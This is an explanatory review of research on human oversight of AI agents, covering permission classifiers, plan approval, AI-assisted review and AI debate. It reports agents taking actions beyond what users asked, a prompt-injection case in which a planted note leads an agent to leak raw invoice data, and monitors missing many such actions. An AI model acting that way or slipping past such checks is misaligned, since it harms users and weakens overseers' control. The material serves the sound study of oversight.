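The experiment measured people clicking through a long series of mostly safe requests. It didn't measure how well they would judge the few cases a good filter picked out, which matters most for oversight. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, which might have made them careless, but ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off, and in those sessions a filter adds checking that nobody was doing.

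A clearly dangerous command is also an easy test for an AI. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the April version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but not how far the agent could go. The system missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to project files. Among the 160 that reached it, the classifier missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from the 17% to a different workload, and Anthropic has since strengthened the filter. Still, ambiguous instructions are common, and they are cases where a person's judgment would be useful.

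Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among the sessions its safety pipeline flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode ones. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Two outside organisations also tested the filter. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes in response. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. It ran each one ten times, and none succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Repeating one attack gives little information about other attacks, so the rule of three is better applied to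 the 72 different attacks. That puts the success rate below about 4%, compared with about 0.4% if all 720 attempts had been independent. The filter may also have contributed little to this result, because the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it. The developer Simon Willison discussed the results in a 2026 blog post and wanted more independent confirmation.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. It reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and according to Vorwerck, the time between interruptions is nine times what it was. The company made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and in October announced the same for most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new terminal and VS Code sessions in current versions of Claude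 Code start in auto mode on every plan, although users can switch back.

There is good evidence that the filter works better than habitual clicking, but not that it works better than careful review, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. The company still recommends that people personally check high-stakes changes to live systems. One engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed verifies each action by hand when his agents touch his company's production infrastructure.

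### Approving plans and setting rules

People object more often when they review a whole plan than when they review a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of single permission requests. A plan arrives while the user is thinking about the task, and one decision about it can cover hundreds of later actions. However, users may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% rate is evidence that they read plans but not that they would spot a dangerous one.

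In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and people could take part at either stage. Their involvement helped fix flawed plans and mistakes in carrying them out. It also made some plans worse, and it didn't teach people when to trust the agent, perhaps because wrong plans often looked plausible.

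A sound plan can also go wrong after approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

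Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When shown the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. A version that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect lowered the rate to 24.2%, though the sample was too small to be sure that it worked better than the full log.

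But the median decision took 33 seconds with the linked version, compared with 16 with the plain prompt, so a reviewer could judge only about half as many cases in the same time. People also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. The linked version relies on a monitor to find the relevant steps. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have received no warning about the rest.

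Standing rules can cover more than plans, since one rule can apply to any number of actions. The shop owner could forbid her agents to spend more than $5,000 without asking, and writing that rule would take the same effort for 40 decisions as for 40,000. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether ordinary people would use rules this way. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

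Some participants allowed or denied every action one by one, some decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, and some wrote four rules in advance. The rules covered spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unwanted actions, those with the AI reviewer blocked 54%, and those who wrote rules blocked about 40%.

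The main reason was that 81% of the rules were set to "ask". Those rules sent the decisions back to the participants, who then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Where people had chosen "allow" or "never", the rules blocked 31 of 46 unwanted actions. That comparison favours firm rules, but cautious people may have been more likely to write "never". Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules, the total saving was about 13 seconds and could have been due to chance.

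The saving might have been larger over a longer day, since people write each rule only once. But an "ask" rule saves nothing on the cases it covers, so rules can keep up with AI output only if people are willing to decide cases in advance. An AI may still have to interpret the rules. Yan also built a classifier to match software tools to the rules, and in a simulation it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

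### Mammography as a case with known outcomes

Unlike tests of coding agents, breast cancer screening provides a later record of what the reviewers missed. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks.

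This approach cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers. The final results, published in January 2026, concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* calls their frequency a central measure of how effective a screening test is. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give these figures:

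| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the first row as a 12% reduction, from 93 cases to 82. The trial doesn't establish a reduction. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which includes no difference at all. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they succeeded, narrowly.

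The gain in sensitivity is firmer, but it may overstate the benefit. After two years, the group screened with AI had 420 known cancers and the group screened without it had 355, although the groups were randomly assigned and nearly equal in size. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, and some might never have caused trouble. Finding either kind raises the measured sensitivity, but only finding the first kind is clearly useful.

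Even so, this is much better evidence than most overseers will have. Radiologists answer the same question about every image, and cancer is common enough to count, at about 8 cases per 1,000 women in the AI group. Most missed cancers that matter eventually cause symptoms, even if no one suspects the filter. Tumours also don't adapt to the filter the way an attacker can, by trying until a malicious instruction gets through. Yet a trial with more than 100,000 people and two years of follow-up left it unclear whether AI had lowered the number of interval cancers. No comparable trial is feasible for a disaster that happens once in a million cases.

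The trial also kept a radiologist on every mammogram, as Gommers stressed to ecancer. Routing can therefore save at most half of the reading, by sending every mammogram to one radiologist instead of two. The 44% reduction lets the same radiologists read about 1.8 times as many mammograms. That is valuable where the number of patients is fairly stable, but if AI output doubled every six months, the same gain would be used up in five months.

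### Who holds the judgment when a filter chooses?

The MASAI filter determined how much human attention each case received, but it didn't clear any woman on its own. Auto mode saves far more attention because nobody looks at most of the actions it allows. For those actions, the AI makes the judgment instead of a person. People still have some influence because they set rules, such as which actions the AI must never allow, but the AI applies those rules to each case.

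The owner can't tell how good the filter is by looking only at the cases it flags. Suppose her shop makes 100,000 decisions, and the filter sends her 1,000 of them, in which she finds 100 faults. She then checks 300 of the other 99,000 at random and finds no faults. The fault rate among the 99,000 is probably below 1%, but that still allows for up to 990 faults. The filter could therefore have missed 990 of 1,090 faults, or about 91%.

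To show with 95% confidence that the filter missed no more than a tenth of all faults, she would have to check more than 20,000 of the cases it passed over and find no faults. This would take well over a year of her time. She can spread the work over many months only if the agents and the filter don't change much in that time.

Planting known faults takes less effort. If the owner adds 300 fake but realistic bad decisions to the stream and the filter flags every one, it probably misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. This test can't cover kinds of fault nobody has thought of, so she still needs some random checks. She should judge the randomly chosen cases without knowing which ones the filter passed over, and spend the full six minutes on each.

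The auditor's judgment also has to be independent of the filter's. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions started with those its own pipeline had flagged and used an AI to grade them, so it could have missed any harm that all of these systems fail to recognise. Having people grade a random sample of unflagged sessions would be a better test.

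## Do people judge better when AI prepares the case?

AI can also help a person judge a case once it reaches her. Suppose the furniture shop owner has six minutes to review a 30-page contract with a sawmill. An AI could summarize the contract, quote the clauses on price and safety as evidence, or write a critique listing its faults. It could suggest two or three answers, such as signing or asking for a shorter term, with reasons for each. It could also break the review into subtasks, complete those where its confidence is high, and leave her the rest.

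Researchers test AI help on cases with known answers. People judge the cases alone, an AI judges them alone, and then people judge them with the AI's help. The help may make people more accurate but still leave them less accurate than the AI, in which case the owner would get better decisions by letting the AI decide alone. Researchers use the term "human-AI complementarity" when people and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

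*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 early experiments, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than either, but when the AI alone did better, adding people usually made the results worse. Combining them also tended to reduce accuracy on decisions, which are what oversight consists of, and to improve results on creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

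Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that finds faults in computer code, outperformed individual people, and that a person working with it could not do better than the model alone.

### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for cases where people still had the advantage. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. For each sentence, an AI built on Gemini 1.5 Pro searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the AI 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

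The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online raters averaged 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the majority vote on those 280 and the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% overall, or about 30 more correct answers than the AI alone.

With this kind of routing, people had to judge only 15% of the sentences, so the same raters could cover nearly seven times as many. If AI output doubled every six months, the extra output would use up that gain in about 17 months. The accuracy figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

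The saving also leaves some of the AI's errors unchecked, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. The percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and only 111 of them were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The AI was confident about the other 125, so no person would see them under this scheme.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of help on the doubtful sentences. They gave each form to a separate group of about 72 raters and compared these groups with one that had no help. Every form consisted of parts of the same AI's work: its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters for two of the nine forms.

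| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is unpublished but follows from the other figures. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict clearly relied on them too much. They misjudged many sentences that similar people had judged correctly without help, even though the screen warned them that the AI might be mistaken.

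A busy rater can accept the AI's verdict without weighing the evidence, and the AI's reasoning presents that evidence in the verdict's favour. Showing only the verdict, without reasoning or confidence, did not lower accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Raters who see only quotations have to weigh the evidence themselves, and the quotations may be sound even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Showing raters two opposing write-ups, as in a very short AI debate, avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy.

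Raters still over-relied on the full output when they could double their hourly pay by scoring at least 80%. The bonus did raise unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%.

In the final combination, the researchers showed raters only the search results and quotations, took their majority vote on the 280 doubtful sentences and used the AI's verdict for the rest. This reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the doubtful sentences went to raters without help. But the 89.3% came from an earlier round of raters, and the new round was open to people who had since practised the task.

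A later round suggests that practice accounted for much of the difference. Unaided raters now got 74.1% of the doubtful sentences right, up from 67.3%. Routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, a difference too small to matter. The full output, with verdict and confidence, now lowered raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%. Quotations presumably help novices most because practised raters can find good sources themselves.

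Every form of help also made raters slower. Evidence improved accuracy but reduced volume by lowering r × m in the capacity equation. All of the saving in human time came from routing.

### Fewer corrections behind the same accuracy

Fact-checking with a search engine suits people unusually well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, including science questions, long stories and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. The researchers collected 1,886 questions and recruited more than 420 participants. On the 952 questions used to score routing, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

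Routing raised the total to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The experiment was too small to distinguish this gain from chance. Routing also had little room to help, since people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. So most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

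Having the AI break the case into subtasks had more varied results. It seemed to help with long stories and factual searches, though each result is based on few questions, and it didn't help overseers detect deception. An overseer who answers only the questions an AI sets her can't notice what the AI has left out. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI would ask only about gardening and never whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

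Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) followed in October with *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study with 416 raters and 3,957 questions. The questions came in eight sets, with tasks such as spotting lies, sabotage and unsafe instructions to household robots. Three raters voted on each question. Without AI help, they were about as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (62.5% against 65.3%).

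Other raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's ranking and confidence to avoid steering the raters. The table gives the results per 1,000 questions.

| | Unaided | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People right, of the 653 questions the AI gets right | 498 | 546 |
| People right, of the 347 questions the AI gets wrong | 127 | 71 |
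| Total right | 625 | 617 |
| Correction rate | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Subtasks prepared by Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a similar effect. The correction rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8% while overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, so an organisation that tracked only accuracy would have recorded an improvement.

Hiding the AI's ranking of the candidate answers was not enough to keep raters independent. When the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection test and 16% on a test of which reply a user would prefer. In one lie-detection case, a trading AI bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. All three unaided raters correctly judged that the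 report was not deceptive, but all three who saw the candidate answers called it deceptive. The latter were less confident, so they seem to have followed the AI despite their doubts.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. On the robot-safety test, 11 people answered unaided and 21 answered with candidate answers, so a few careful or careless people could have shifted the result. On the factual questions, the AI that wrote the candidate answers had no web search, while the version used to measure its accuracy did. People's accuracy on one factual test was 26.3 points lower with candidate answers, and the AI's lack of web search may explain part of that drop.

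Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently, which unaided raters answered badly. Still, in all three projects, people did little to correct the AI once they had seen its conclusions. The projects used different models and tasks, but they aren't fully independent because Rishub Jain led or jointly led each of them.

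### Why routing captures so little

Suppose a perfect selector looked at each pair of answers and always chose a correct one if there was one. In Shi and colleagues' data, people alone were right on 12.7% of questions and Sonnet alone on 15.5%. If Ω is the first share and R the second, the selector beats the better of the two sources by

gain = min(Ω, R)

which here is 12.7 points. That would lift accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

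A second AI would add less to Sonnet than unaided people would. On the held-out test questions, a perfect selector would score 74.9% when choosing between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers, and 79.1% when choosing between Sonnet's and people's. People and Gemini were about equally accurate, so people's errors must overlap less with Sonnet's than Gemini's do. This is some of the best evidence that human judgment adds something that another AI does not.

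Part of the ceiling comes from luck, however. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip is right on half of the questions the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right 65.3% of the time, a perfect selector choosing between its answer and the coin's would score about 83%, even though the coin adds no information. No real selector could reach that score, because nothing would indicate when the coin was right.

Real routing fell far short of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination in hindsight, the average result was 0.3 points below using the better source alone. Sonnet paired with unaided people did better than most, rising from 67.0% to 68.0%, about one point of a possible twelve.

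Sending a case to a person can lose a correct answer as well as gain one. Sending people a random half of the questions would gain half of Ω, about 6.4 points, and lose half of R, about 7.8 points. Routing therefore helps only if there is a way to tell which cases people would correct and which they would get wrong, and the AI's confidence is a weak guide. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, confidence was no better than guessing.

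Routing questions by the AI's confidence works worst where oversight matters most. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, so the routing kept Sonnet's answer. One rule, fitted to Gemini's results, sent no questions to people and missed 418 available corrections. Another method had an AI route questions by their content, using patterns from Xu and colleagues' earlier work, such as people's skill at recognising everyday fraud, but those patterns did not hold in the new tests.

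Helping people also makes routing less useful. When people saw candidate answers, they were right and Sonnet wrong on only about 7% of questions, so the perfect selector's score would fall from 78.0% to about 72.4%. An organisation that wants to combine human and AI verdicts may therefore do better by collecting the human verdicts first.

### When checking raises confidence in wrong answers

Perhaps people defer to AI because they don't have time to check it. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Before doing the research, participants saw GPT-4's answer and learned that its answers were usually right. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer.

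The participants with research questions got 73% right and those without got 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so accepting every answer would have produced slightly better results than about 1,700 hours of research. Research also raised people's confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers. One participant who found nothing that disputed the AI wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

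The researchers describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Becoming more confident after a search turns up no objection is reasonable if the search would probably have found a real error. Here it often wouldn't have, because experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The research had some value, since participants moved more towards right answers than towards wrong ones, but it was too weak for the subjects they were checking.

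Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential result in favour of AI assistance. In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, people who could chat with an AI did better than either the AI alone or unaided people on exam questions and questions about long stories. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the AI had contributed to this. But in the exam transcripts, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly, and accuracy was highest when participants sent none.

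This pattern fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the AI's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the AI is right on 70% of the rest. She would score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, which looks like successful teamwork. But she can correct the AI only on questions she can already answer, so once the AI knows everything she does, she can no longer correct it.

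The reanalysis probably explains only part of the original result. People may have sent more messages because a question was hard, in which case the messages didn't cause the errors. The pattern also didn't appear in the story questions. Participants couldn't read a whole story in the five minutes they had, so they had no prior knowledge to rely on, yet the combination still helped. Free conversation went worse when Recchia and colleagues tried it themselves. People who could question GPT-3.5 freely scored 69%, compared with 75% for the model alone.

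### Checking quotations in a court file

The strongest favourable evidence comes from a task where an overseer can check the AI's answer quickly. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court may grant the creditor a default judgment, meaning a win without a contest. The Superior Court of Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases, and its research attorneys have about four minutes for each. Worledge, Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. They found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment.

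The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it recommends a verdict and quotes the passages it relies on. Software checks that each quotation appears in the file and highlights it on the original page. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student was given 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each.

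Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They improved most on facts that were hard to find in the files, which averaged about 55 pages. For example, they made 62% fewer errors when judging whether the files supported the amount of the debt. Unaided students caught 11 of the 18 requests for too much money, while assisted students caught 17.

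The assisted students also caught most of the AI's mistakes, although the AI showed them a verdict each time. They over-relied on it somewhat, since unaided students were slightly more accurate on the items the AI had got wrong. Averaged over the seven requirements, the published figures are about 88% for unaided students, 93% for the AI alone and 94% for students with the AI. Worledge and colleagues don't show that the difference between the last two figures is more than chance.

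The ease of checking the assistant's claims probably explains much of the difference from the other experiments. If the assistant reports that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 and highlights the sentence, a student can confirm it in seconds, whereas a non-expert checking a claim about surgery has no such sentence to consult. Quotations protect less well against omissions, because a student who confirms the highlighted date may never see another page that contradicts it.

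The form of the help matters even within legal work. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which AI summaries of legal complaints didn't save law students time or improve their work. But highlighting passages in the complaints cut their time by 30% without measurably lowering quality.

The time saved in the court study would let the same staff judge about 35% more requirements. Some of this extra capacity may disappear if debt buyers use AI to file more cases, as Worledge and colleagues expect. If the number of cases doubled every six months, the added cases would use up this extra capacity in less than three months.

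### What happens as AI improves

People kept most of their ability to correct the AI when they judged without seeing its conclusions, saw evidence but no verdict, or could quickly check a verdict against a quotation. Shi and colleagues suggest having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but did not test this.

None of this guarantees that people's corrections will keep improving the results as AI gets better. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to estimate when they will. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and suppose that these probabilities are accurate on average. Accepting the AI's verdict is then right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees x judges the statement correctly. Sending the statement to a person improves accuracy only if

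V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

If the AI is 95% sure and people who see that figure are right 90% of the time, involving them lowers accuracy by five percentage points. But involving them raises accuracy by 15 points if the AI is 55% sure and they are right 70% of the time.

In an online fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, the best policy accepted the AI's confident verdicts and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases barely improved on letting them judge alone. When participants saw a confident assessment, they gave it too little weight, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The same person can follow an AI too often when it is wrong and not often enough when it is right, as Jain and colleagues' raters did.

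Agarwal and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy still sent a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and was negligibly more accurate than accepting every AI verdict. The researchers ran no new experiment with people, so this result is a projection from the original participants' behaviour. It assumes that V(x) stays the same. V(x) could fall, because statements that leave a stronger AI unsure may also be harder for people, but experts or better tools might raise it.

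The method also relies on the AI's probabilities being right on average, and in the deception tests they were not. An AI that is confidently wrong about its own misconduct would never send the case to a person.

The shortage of suitable tests is another sign that people can now do little to improve on AI verdicts. When Shi and colleagues looked for questions that both people and AI sometimes get wrong, they most often rejected a test because AI already did too well on it. On one, which involved finding hidden backdoors in code, the AI they used for screening scored 95.8%, equivalent to 42 errors in 1,000 cases. If unaided people judged all 1,000 with the same success rates as in the main experiment, they would correct about 15 of those errors but get about 227 cases wrong that the AI had got right.

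## Can debates between AIs make a few human judgments go further?

An overseer who hears only one AI's case may never learn what it left out. In AI debate, a second AI tries to win by finding flaws in the first AI's case, and a person judges only the point on which the two disagree. If that point stays small as the AI work being checked grows, the same amount of human effort could check more and more of it. Debate has a stronger theoretical case for this than other forms of AI assistance, but its practical record is weaker. In Jain and colleagues' study, very short debates didn't improve accuracy.

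### How a debate narrows a dispute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs on a zero-sum game. Two AIs see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI sees nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of arguments about Alaska and Bali. If both AIs argue well, they pick the line of argument that matters most, so one path through the tree of possible arguments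 is evidence about the whole tree.

The answer depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an open empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two AIs competed to choose the pixels.

Debate can quickly narrow a very large dispute. Suppose Alice reports the furniture shop's total refunds over a million transactions, and Bob says the total is wrong. Alice gives a subtotal for each half of the transactions, and Bob names the half he thinks is wrong. They keep splitting the disputed half in the same way. After 20 splits they disagree about a single refund, which the owner can look up. With two million transactions, they would need only one more split.

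Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured how much of a debate the judge has to read. If a computation has s basic steps, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, or yes-or-no answers, from the debate and the original question. That is 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. If the work doubled every six months, the judge would have to read one more bit every six months, whereas an overseer who checks everything would need twice the capacity.

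A bit is a poor measure of attention, though. One disputed bit could be the answer to "was this refund $40?" or to "is this sawmill's safety record acceptable?", and the owner might need an afternoon to answer the second question. The result also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw in an opponent's argument.

### A fixed number of human judgments

Because real AIs have limited computing power, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a version of debate that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited power. One debater writes out every step of its argument, the other points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.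 In a debate about a legal contract, a person would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand.

The theorem has demanding conditions. People must be able to check the whole argument, given enough time. Alice must write all of it out, so the AIs' work still grows with the argument's length. Both AIs must also predict very accurately how people would answer any question that comes up, because they rely on those predictions while preparing their cases.

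When people's answers vary, the conclusion must also not be too sensitive to them. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by one percentage point on every question people are asked, the probability of the final conclusion must shift by at most K points. The number of human answers needed then grows with K², but not with the length of the argument.

The paper illustrates this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods and estimates that 75% of people would agree that the flaw is there. If Bob objects, human raters judge that one study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

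The theorem guarantees that the number of human judgments stays constant, but not that an organisation could afford them. The published protocol calls for 192 × (150K)² × ln(100) human answers to the disputed question, which is about 20 million when K is 1. A practical version would presumably need far fewer, because mathematicians often choose generous constants to keep a proof simple.

People make these judgments only during training. Once the system is in use, Bob checks Alice, and the system accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects. Irving and colleagues suggested that the trained AI could even answer without a debate. Because human time is expensive, they also proposed training another AI to predict the human judge's verdicts, so that it could judge most of the training debates.

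In this arrangement, AI output can grow without limit while human effort stays fixed, but people have checked only the training, not the work that follows. If the shop owner wanted to settle disputes over actual decisions, the theorem would limit her effort per debate but not the number of debates. At six minutes each, 4,000 debates a day would take her 400 hours. She could save time by having the AIs debate a single claim about all of the day's decisions, provided it was a kind of claim that debate can handle.

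### Flaws that neither AI can find

Bob helps only if he can find the faulty step. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into so many hard pieces that neither debater can tell which one is wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from arithmetic. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate before a judge whether a huge number is prime. The number is the product of two primes, and a quick test shows both AIs that it isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to say which, he would have to find the factors, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he picks a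 range at random, Alice will probably be right about it, and the judge will side with her.

The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making Alice write out an argument in which each step is easy to check. But this gives up much of what made debate attractive, since the AIs can no longer zoom in on one part of an argument too long to write down. Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, tries to keep that ability by giving Bob an easier job:

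1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger. Suppose she hides one false sub-claim among ten, and neither AI knows which one it is. Bob can give each sub-claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she picks a true one again in the next round, it is off by about one point. Alice therefore can't profit from hiding a flaw that she can't locate herself.

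Bob can also defeat some honest arguments this way, by doubting many sub-claims a little. Alice's argument therefore has to be stable, which means that if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Here ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition in July 2026 because an error in the original had undermined the main theorem. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. This errs on the side of safety, but some correct work would go unused.

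The method also requires a lot of computation from the AIs. In the proof, Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per step. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and over a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average across questions, so the protocol could still fail on a particular one.

### A rule against fragile claims

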